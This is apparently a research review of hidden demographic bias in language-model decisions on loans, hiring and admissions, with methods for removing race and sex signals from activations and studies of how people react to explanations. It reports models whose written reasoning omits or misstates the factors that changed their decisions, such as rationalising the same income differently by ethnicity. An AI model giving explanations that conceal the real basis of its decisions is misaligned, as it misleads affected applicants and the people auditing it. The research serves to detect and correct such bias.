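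In the loan test that varied only a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, or about 93 more approvals in 2,500 applications. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed when that sentence changed.

The model did not necessarily conceal religion's role in the other 87.6 per cent. The researchers ran each version once, with a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, so some pairs would have flipped even if the applications had been identical. An accurate explanation would not cite religion in those cases. Among decisions that religion did change, the share with reasoning that cited it could be considerably higher than 12.4 per cent.

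The result for ethnicity is harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of flipped decisions. The reported p-value implies that flips in favour of minority applicants outnumbered flips against them by roughly four to one, so chance probably accounts for less than half of the flips.

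In one of these pairs, a janitor named Andre Thompson reports an income of $156,564. When the application lists him as Caucasian, the reasoning describes this income as suspiciously high for a janitor, raises the possibility of fraud and recommends refusing the loan. When the application lists him as African American, the reasoning describes the same income as "a strong income level" and he gets the loan.

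### Whom the hidden factors favoured

The program found 52 unverbalized biases in all:

| | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points. Excluding Grok, all 22 gender biases across the three tasks favoured women, and all 21 biases involving race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The program often tested the same thing in several ways, so these 43 biases are not all distinct. For example, four of Claude Sonnet 4's six hiring biases are versions of gender bias.

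Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice, but they have no direct evidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of hiring decisions by 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, is consistent with this idea. Each model was given pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured white applicants or men, and most favoured Black applicants, women or both. But the models differed in many ways besides their safety training, so the change may have other causes. They also answered only "yes" or "no", so the audit offers no evidence about their reasons.

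The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports 2024 experiments in which GPT-4 and six other models were generally more willing to hire women than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. Asking the models for reasons made them less willing to hire anyone but did not consistently reduce the gender bias.

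The results on race also depend on how well the program can change the racial signal in a CV without changing anything else. Some versions add membership of a historically Black fraternity, which also gives the applicant an extra line on the CV. For age, the program added early jobs or shortened the career, so older applicants also had more experience. The quality check rejected every age pair it sampled, so the absence of age from the hiring results is not evidence that age had no effect.

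Some biases concerned how people write. Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with grammatical errors, but it mentioned the language in its reasoning for only 1 per cent of the decisions that differed between the two versions. When asked to justify a refusal, the model wrote about the credit score, which was the same in both versions. For immigrants, language errors can be a proxy for national origin.

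### Factors the models did cite

Most factors that affected decisions appeared in the written reasoning. In the loan task, 99 factors significantly shifted QwQ-32B's decisions, and the program filtered out 96 of them because the reasoning cited them often enough. In hiring, living near the job raised an applicant's chances by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location every time location changed the decision.

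A factor can influence a model's decisions in two tasks but be disclosed in the explanations for only one. In one hiring test, English proficiency shifted decisions by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it in 79 per cent of responses. An employer who read that reasoning could see that language was a factor, and might agree that it matters for the job but object to the size of the effect. A bank that read the loan explanations would not have been alerted to the influence of English proficiency.

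Models also differed in how much they disclosed. When reading ordinary university applications, Grok 4.1 Fast commented on whether the applicant belonged to a racial minority in 67.5 per cent of its answers, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6 per cent. Grok sometimes guessed an applicant's race from her name and counted it in her favour because she would add diversity.

That makes Grok easier to monitor, but not necessarily more honest. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant to the finances, which would be false if the background had changed the decision. Frequent mentions of race also don't prove that race had an effect. The researchers say that the same bias operates in Grok and GPT-4.1, but when a model cites a factor often, their program drops that factor before testing whether it changes the model's decisions.

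Training a model to reason at length may not make it more open about the factors that influence its decisions. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ had extensive training in reasoning. On loan decisions, the program excluded 97.0 per cent of QwQ's influential factors and 97.2 per cent of Qwen2.5's because the models cited them openly, and it found three unverbalized biases in each model. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Chua and Evans, in which reasoning models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for other models. A planted hint may be easier to report than an association learned from millions of documents, but one pair of models on one task is weak evidence for that.

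Other research gives a more favourable view of models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict what the first will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But they could still hide bias. If religion changes four decisions in 100, an explanation that covers everything except religion can still improve predictions a great deal.

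Training may also improve explanations directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to explain their text classifications, using the word that an attribution method ranked highest as the correct explanation. A model trained this way would also learn the attribution method's mistakes, including any failure to recognise a proxy.

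### Bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer

If a model's written reasoning fully explained its decisions, biased answers would usually follow biased reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with five openly available models on the BBQ benchmark, covering 11 kinds of bias. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, the level at which one accounts for only 36 per cent of the variation in the other.

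Some of the mismatch may come from measurement error. The researchers used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to label which reasoning was biased, and errors in those labels would make even a perfect relationship appear weaker. Searching for the names of groups would not have been a better method, because a sentence such as "The context does not state that a Hindu is the one selling ..." names a group but is not biased.

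The reasoning did affect the answers, despite the weak correlation. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect.

In other experiments, models stated the stereotype openly in their reasoning. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 examples of reasoning that had led to wrong answers, mainly on BBQ. Annotators found a stereotype used as the main justification in 85 per cent of them, and irrelevant or invented information in 74 per cent. Because the sample included only wrong answers, these percentages do not show how often models reason this way overall.

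The tasks may explain the difference from the loan results. An ambiguous BBQ question contains no good reason to choose either person, so a model that chooses one has to rely on a stereotype or invent something. A loan application provides an income, a credit score and a debt ratio, any of which can justify either decision. If so, hidden bias should be most common in decisions about applicants with mixed records, which are also the decisions people most want explained.

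Luo and colleagues also compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions of similar models. The largest reasoning model correctly answered "unknown" to 91.7 per cent of ambiguous questions, against 98.7 per cent for its counterpart, and chose stereotyped answers more often. When the context did contain the answer, the reasoning model was right more often, at 95.4 per cent against 89.7. Yet the two smaller reasoning models had learned to depend on writing out their reasoning before answering, and switching it off made them less accurate and more biased.

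Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, asked whether adding "Let's think step by step" reduces gender bias. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions to which "unknown" was always the right answer. They report how often each model chose "unknown" and how far its other answers leaned towards the stereotype. Multiplying the share of other answers by that lean gives the number of percentage points by which stereotyped answers outnumbered their opposites, shown here without and with step-by-step reasoning:

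| | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4 → 1.4 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 10.2 → 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 → 0.0 | 7.4 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 7.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.4 → 0.3 | 10.3 → 22.3 | 12.6 → 25.1 |

Reasoning nearly removed the bias of the two smaller models on BBQ, the best-known test, but not on StereoSet. On two tests, it doubled the bias of QwQ, the only one of the five models trained specifically to reason. A developer who checked only BBQ would conclude that asking a model for reasons solves the problem of bias.

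The researchers also labelled 257 examples of the reasoning by hand and trained classifiers on them to label more than 27,000. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before answers of "unknown". The patterns that came before biased answers included openly biased statements, but also cases where the model contradicted its own reasoning or replaced the question with a different one. A reviewer who looked only for sexist remarks or bad logic would miss many biased answers.

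### Different explanations for the same decision

A model could also give some groups worse explanations even if it decided every case fairly. Veldanda tested this by giving models the decision and asking them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, and each had two versions that differed only in the person's name or group. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B.

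The paper reports highly significant disparities on all eight of its measures, which include length, tone, reading level and the number of distinct reasons, but its statistical test cannot support this claim. The test checks whether the typical absolute difference between two explanations is above zero. If one explanation has 100 words and the other 110, the difference is 10 whichever group got the longer one, so almost any two non-identical texts will count as a disparity. Explanations for two men with different names would probably show a disparity too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

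The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.6 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read. Explanations did not differ significantly by race or age. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and the religious comparison rests on only eight scenarios. Longer explanations are also not always better, and no people rated these.

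Qwen3 32B produced the largest differences in length, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another. This could be an artefact of the study's 512-token limit on each response. The limit included the model's preliminary reasoning, which the study then deleted, so long reasoning may have left little room for the explanation. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well for everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

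### Models released since these tests

BBQ is now too easy to reveal much bias in the strongest models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of bias to ten leading models and found BBQ scores close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00, although the search for unverbalized biases had found ten in its decisions.

Some newer models still handle hints about a person's group poorly. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that state the group with questions that only imply it, and asks models to reason step by step. On ambiguous questions about age, Claude 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 95 per cent of the time when the question stated the group and 39 per cent when the question only implied it. For gender, it scored at least 97 per cent either way. CVs rarely state age or race, so the implied version is closer to the text an employer's model would process.

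In a November 2026 study of hiring, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs from 11 occupations, and varied the applicant's gender, ethnicity and region of origin. None of these changes had a significant effect on scores or rankings. The average differences between groups were at most about a third of a point on a 100-point scale.

The models' decisions were unstable, however. When the researchers ran the same CVs seven times, an average of 30 per cent of the five-person shortlist changed for GPT-6 Luna and 18 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this noise can hide a real bias. The noise also limits what written reasons can explain, because an applicant can make the shortlist in one run and miss it in the next with the same CV.

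The study did not compare the models' reasons with their decisions. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the search for unverbalized biases using models of this generation, so it is unknown whether their reasoning omits fewer of the factors that affect their decisions than earlier models' reasoning did.

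## Finding and removing race and sex signals inside a language model

People who run a language model on their own computers can examine the numbers it computes before it writes anything, so they do not have to rely on its written reasons. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to an applicant's race or sex, and have tried to stop these patterns from affecting the model's decisions.

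### When instructions against bias stop working

An employer's simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on fairness in hiring. They gave models real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each person. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions worked, and four openly available models had race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less.

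The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same instructions against bias in place, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described a job at Meta.

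The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so those passages do not seem to explain the direction of the bias. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the race gap, but adding the demand for top candidates brought it back. For that last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tests one prompt therefore learns little about how the model will behave with another.

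Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers added one line to anonymised CVs stating that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white colleges in the same two cities. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. It accepted one CV under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same CV under the name "Todd Baker". In both explanations, the model wrote that the format could be more polished, but it treated this as grounds for rejection only in Baker's.

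### Moving every applicant to the same point

Subtracting one group's average activations from another's can give a direction for race or sex in a language model, just as it gave the "doctor" direction in the photograph example. The model has a separate list of activations, v, for each token at each layer.

Karvonen and Marks used such directions to edit the activations. For each layer, the procedure for sex is:

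1. Run the model on texts about men and on texts about women, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its usual variation (its standard deviation), so that numbers with a wide range do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
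4. Whenever the model processes a new text, replace each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far v lies along u, so the formula moves every activation to the midpoint along u and leaves its components at right angles to u unchanged.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (1.1, 2.0) for men and (−0.1, 2.0) for women. The direction is u = (1, 0) and the midpoint is b = 0.5. An applicant whose activation is v = (1.3, 2.0) lies at 1.3 along the direction, which is 0.8 past the midpoint. Subtracting 0.8 from the first number gives (0.5, 2.0). A second applicant's activation of (−0.2, 2.0) also becomes (0.5, 2.0), so the later layers receive the same activation for both applicants.

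Setting the first number to zero is simpler and worked for two of the models, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because it pushed their activations too far from the values that later layers normally receive. Using the midpoint changes the activations less. The researchers applied the edits for race and sex to every token at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to reconstruct the signal from what remains.

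### Results and side effects

The edits reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. They did so for different companies and for selective hiring. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on the share of candidates whom each model accepted, all in per cent:

| | MMLU score | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
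|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B. Its acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 percentage points in the realistic test. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can hardly explain the whole increase. Raising white candidates to the Black candidates' acceptance rate would add half of the race gap to the average, and raising men to the women's rate would add half of the sex gap. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, closing them this way would add only 12 points. An employer who used the edited model would interview a quarter more people, and the experiment does not show whether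 the additional candidates were good.

The method also requires access to the activations. An employer who pays to use GPT-4o over the internet cannot apply it.

### Signals that the direction misses

The direction came from a small set of scenarios invented by a language model, in which names, pronouns or explicit statements indicated race and sex, so it represents whatever distinguishes the groups in those scenarios. Its success on real CVs and in the college test is evidence that it captures something more general. In the college test, it reduced the gap even though the scenarios had signalled race in other ways. Colleges also differ in prestige, which could have explained the gap, but Karvonen and Marks regard this reduction as their best evidence that race was behind it.

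Colleges are only one such signal. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models can infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages listed in an anonymised CV, and can infer gender from hobbies and other activities. These clues may affect activations differently from names. In the two-number example, suppose a woman's hobbies also lower the second number, so that her activation is (−0.2, 1.6) and an equally qualified man's is (1.3, 2.0). The edit changes these to (0.5, 1.6) and (0.5, 2.0). If later layers use the second number, her hobbies can still prevent her from getting an interview.

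In an earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that race takes up far more than one direction in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, that made admissions and hiring decisions. They searched for a set of directions where replacing one applicant's values with another's would change the decision just as swapping their names would. The best results needed 500 of the 2,048 directions in Gemma and 1,000 of the 3,072 in LLaMA.

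They then gave every applicant the average values along these directions. In Gemma's admissions decisions, this reduced their measure of racial inequality from 13.5 to 5.8, on a scale from 0 to 50. Using the directions learned from admissions also reduced inequality in hiring decisions, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject almost everyone. Rejecting everyone makes the measured inequality zero, so a developer has to check acceptance rates as well as inequality.

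Gemma had favoured white applicants when only names indicated race, but when the profile stated race, it accepted 19 per cent of white applicants, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of applicants in the other groups. The edit reduced this inequality too, but erasing all differences between applicants at that layer worked about as well, so the race directions may have contributed little.

Karvonen and Marks chose their training scenarios partly to test for this kind of failure, and their edit transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's. The reason is uncertain because Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt.

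Karvonen and Marks built their edit from scenarios that compared only Black with white people and men with women, so it has no separate direction for other groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. An employer who removed only the race and sex signals could therefore remove the advantages for women and Black candidates but leave the penalty for disabled candidates.

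The study also suggests that disability needs separate treatment inside the model. The researchers compared versions of Olmo-3-32B before and after this training. At the last layer, training had shifted the contribution of being female or Black towards being hired, and that of being disabled slightly away from it. The safety part of the training data had 34 per cent fewer examples arguing for disabled people's equality than for gender equality, and 40 per cent fewer than for racial equality. This may explain the difference, but the researchers did not retrain the model on balanced data to check.

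### A race signal behind equal decisions

A model can represent race without treating applicants differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.1 per cent of the applications with Black names and 27.3 per cent of those with white names. Yet the difference between the two groups' average activations grew through the layers and almost disappeared only at the last one.

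To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, the edits mainly affected applicants with Black names.

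Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing decisions alone is not enough. Their experiment shows that a strong push can change the decisions. However, the natural difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, and they multiplied it by 40, which is far outside the normal range. They repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. Using pushes of equal size would have been fairer.

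The direction of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the realistic hiring tests, in which Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates. Here, pushing the model towards the average for Black names led to refusals. The effect of a race signal may depend on the task, so it is risky to infer a model's bias from its activations without also testing its decisions.

### Removing one learned feature at a time

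Computing a direction from two averages requires someone to choose the groups in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a list of features z, then to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = σ(Wh + c), ĥ = Vz + e.

Here W, V, c and e are numbers learned in training, and σ is a simple function that sets many features to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. There may be 16,000 features, but a given word activates only a few. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In principle, this process could expose a proxy that nobody had thought to test for.

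Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier that predicted professions from biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the training data separated profession from gender. On a balanced test that included female professors and male nurses, it was right 61.9 per cent of the time. The researchers found 67 features that influenced its predictions. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender, and set all 55 to zero. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, and to 93.1 per cent after retraining on the same biased biographies.

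That model, Pythia-70M, was tiny. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger ones. These are the accuracies on balanced biographies, in per cent:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
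| Sparse probing | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |

In the larger models, removing features achieved little until the researchers retrained the classifier. Sparse probing, a simpler method that trains a classifier on a small number of features, came within four points of the full procedure.

Medical records have proved harder than biographies. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) searched two Gemma-2 models for the features that best predicted a patient's race from hospital notes. The strongest feature in each model responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When the researchers increased it, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the models' written reasoning cited race, so someone reading it would have missed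 the association that the features exposed.

Removing the association was harder. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88 per cent of them were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced this to 46 per cent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 per cent. But in more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of a disease in a patient's notes, setting seven or nine race features to zero had almost no effect on the answers. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race is spread out and mixed with medical information. If so, removing it could also remove medical information the doctor needs.

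Other searches have found even less to remove. Tripathy and Buckmann examined features at four layers of their mortgage model and found none that represented race, although the group averages clearly differed. They suggest that the signal may be spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing a single feature never made stereotyped sentences more than 2.4 per cent less likely, and that 41 to 51 per cent of removals, depending on the type of feature, made them more likely.

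Removing many features together can work better, but which features to remove depends on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared features that influence a model's answer with features that are active when a group is mentioned. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the features that influence the answer reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender, and the model could still recognise which names were typical of each group. For assumptions about education, removing those features increased the bias, and removing the features active when a group is mentioned worked better.

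The finding on names suggests that a developer can remove a stereotype without removing knowledge. But *GKnow* (2026) removed individual neurons, the model's own units, instead of learned features. Removing those associated with gender stereotypes also damaged factual knowledge about gender, such as which words refer to women. A test that measures only stereotypes would count that damage as an improvement.

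A feature's effect can also change with the language. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied three models and tested removing features in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6 to 18 per cent of the features they evaluated had consistent effects across languages, and none had consistent effects across social categories such as age, disability and gender identity. An edit that works on English CVs therefore needs a separate test on Spanish ones. Stereotype information was easiest to detect in the middle layers but had most influence on the answer at the last layer, so a developer who intervenes where the signal is clearest may choose the wrong layer.

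## How people judge a biased model once it is explained

A loan officer sees a model's recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and decides whether to follow it. The explanation might affect whether she notices a bias, whether she feels the model is fair, and whether her own decisions treat groups more equally. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, even though they can change in opposite directions.

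### Loan decisions with and without an explanation

Goyal and colleagues measured all three outcomes in their loan experiment, using models they had biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. Their 350 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of them went through four steps:

1. Judge ten applicants, each shown with the model's prediction. Five are women and five are men, and the model predicts that two of the women and three of the men will repay on time.
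2. Rate the model's fairness and give reasons for any disagreement with it.
3. Read that the model approved women at only about two-thirds of the men's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule.
4. Judge ten more applicants and answer the same questions again.

The study had six groups. Three saw only the predictions, and three also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. In each set of three, one group worked with a model that used gender and two worked with a model that used university. At the third step, one of the two university groups in each set also saw a chart of which colleges women mostly attend. The other read only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race.

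Results for the first ten applicants show the effect of explanations alone. The approval ratio is the women's approval rate divided by the men's. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity, and the model alone has a ratio of 0.67. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Effect of adding explanations | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
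| Share who disagreed because of unfairness | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Approval rate for men | −4 points | 0 points |
| Approval ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the bias was direct, explanations made people much more likely to notice the unfairness but also made their decisions less fair. When the bias was indirect, explanations did not help people notice it, as one would expect when an attribution lists the college and not the group it is a proxy for, but people still approved fewer women.

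The participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some who saw the chart that included gender wrote that they had tried to ignore it, and these people tended not to mark women down, but they were too few to change the average. In the university groups, people without explanations relied on their own opinions of colleges. People with explanations followed the model instead, and one wrote that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues think the explanations helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them.

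### What disclosure added

The next table compares each group's second ten applicants with its first ten.

| Change after disclosure | Fairness rating, no explanations | Fairness rating, with explanations | Approval ratio, no explanations | Approval ratio, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender model, bias disclosed | −0.29 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| University model, bias disclosed | −0.21 | −0.43* | +0.04 | +0.10* |
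| University model, bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.42* | −0.66* | +0.06 | +0.16* |

Disclosure worked best for indirect bias, especially when people had both the explanations and the chart of colleges. This is one of the clearer cases of explanations contributing to fairer decisions. Similarly, in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only people with both a warning and a concept explanation rejected the faulty model. People who know that a model is biased, and which input carries the bias, can look for that input in the chart and discount it.

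However, the gain is smaller than it looks. When Goyal and colleagues compared people who had explanations and disclosure with people who had neither, the approval ratio differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 in either direction, and none of the differences was significant. Disclosure had mostly undone the harm that the explanations did. If a bank that now shows its officers only scores added both, the officers could learn more about the bias and still approve the same people.

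The experiment also does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because no group judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure. Practice may therefore account for part of the change. Participants had also just read about the four-fifths rule, and some may have tried to satisfy it because the researchers seemed to want that. The groups without explanations were smaller, with 45 to 51 members compared with 68 or 69 in the others, so a real effect in those groups was harder to detect.

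A lender might also object to demographic parity as the measure of fairness. The researchers had assigned genders to real borrowers so that 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men repaid on time. Following the model's bias therefore made decisions more accurate, by 4 percentage points with the gender model and 2 with the university model. The explanations did harm by the standard of demographic parity but helped if only accuracy counts. A real bank would measure accuracy against its recorded outcomes, which may contain label bias.

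Some participants deferred to the model regardless of what they had read about it. After the disclosure, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who already trusted AI more rated the model as fairer when its bias was indirect, but not when it was direct.

### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

How fair people think a model is depends heavily on which inputs an explanation shows. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) showed this by keeping the recommendations the same while varying the explanations. Their 600 participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer.

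The researchers trained two models with separate vocabularies. One could use only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer. A third of the participants saw the answers with LIME highlighting the first model's most important words, a third saw them with the second model's words highlighted, and a third saw them without highlights. Six answers were wrong, all in line with stereotypes: the models labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

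On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.53 and the model with gendered words 2.54. Yet an applicant would have received the same label from either. The rating followed the vocabulary, not the outcomes. (The group without highlights did not rate fairness, so the study cannot say whether explanations make a model seem fairer than no explanation would.)

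The highlights did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People were correct 59.5 per cent of the time without highlights, 56.9 per cent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a review in which most experiments also found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

The highlights changed the direction of the errors. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3 per cent of the women professors for teachers but 21.9 per cent of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points. Job-related highlights widened it, because people who saw them were less willing to question a man's label as a professor.

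A gap can shrink in this way without anyone judging more accurately. Suppose the model labels ten women as teachers and five of them are really professors. A participant who suspects sexism overrides four of the labels but cannot tell which are wrong. On average, she corrects two professors and mislabels two teachers. She is still right about five of the ten, but she now calls three professors teachers instead of five. This may be worth having, since the stereotype harms the women who miss out on a professor's job advertisement. But it comes only from overriding more labels, and an employer could get a similar shift by changing the model's cutoff.

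It also depends on the explanation showing something that appears related to gender. A biased model whose inputs seem legitimate would produce the job-related highlights, which made the decisions more stereotyped.

People who rated the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its answers, compared with 31 per cent among those who rated it most fair. As the ratings fell, people overrode more of both its right and its wrong answers. They rated the model after the task, so some may have called it unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

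People's opinions about the use of protected attributes can change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which people disliked the use of sex or race until they learned that leaving it out could make results worse for marginalised groups. People who object to seeing "gender" in a chart are thus partly guessing about its consequences, which an explanation of the model's inputs doesn't show.

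### Explanations of a case and of the whole model

Different styles of explanation help people notice different problems. Dodge and colleagues compared four styles in 2019. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, explanations based on particular cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped participants see that the model treated some cases inconsistently. Explanations of how the model uses its inputs made participants more confident that they understood it and led them to rate it as fairer. Participants' existing views about algorithms and fairness also affected their reactions.

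The similar cases would be more useful to the woman whom the bank refused. If three men with her income and debts got loans, she has grounds for a complaint, whereas a general account of the inputs might only reassure her. A bank that chose explanations by how fairly treated they made customers feel would tend to choose the reassuring kind.

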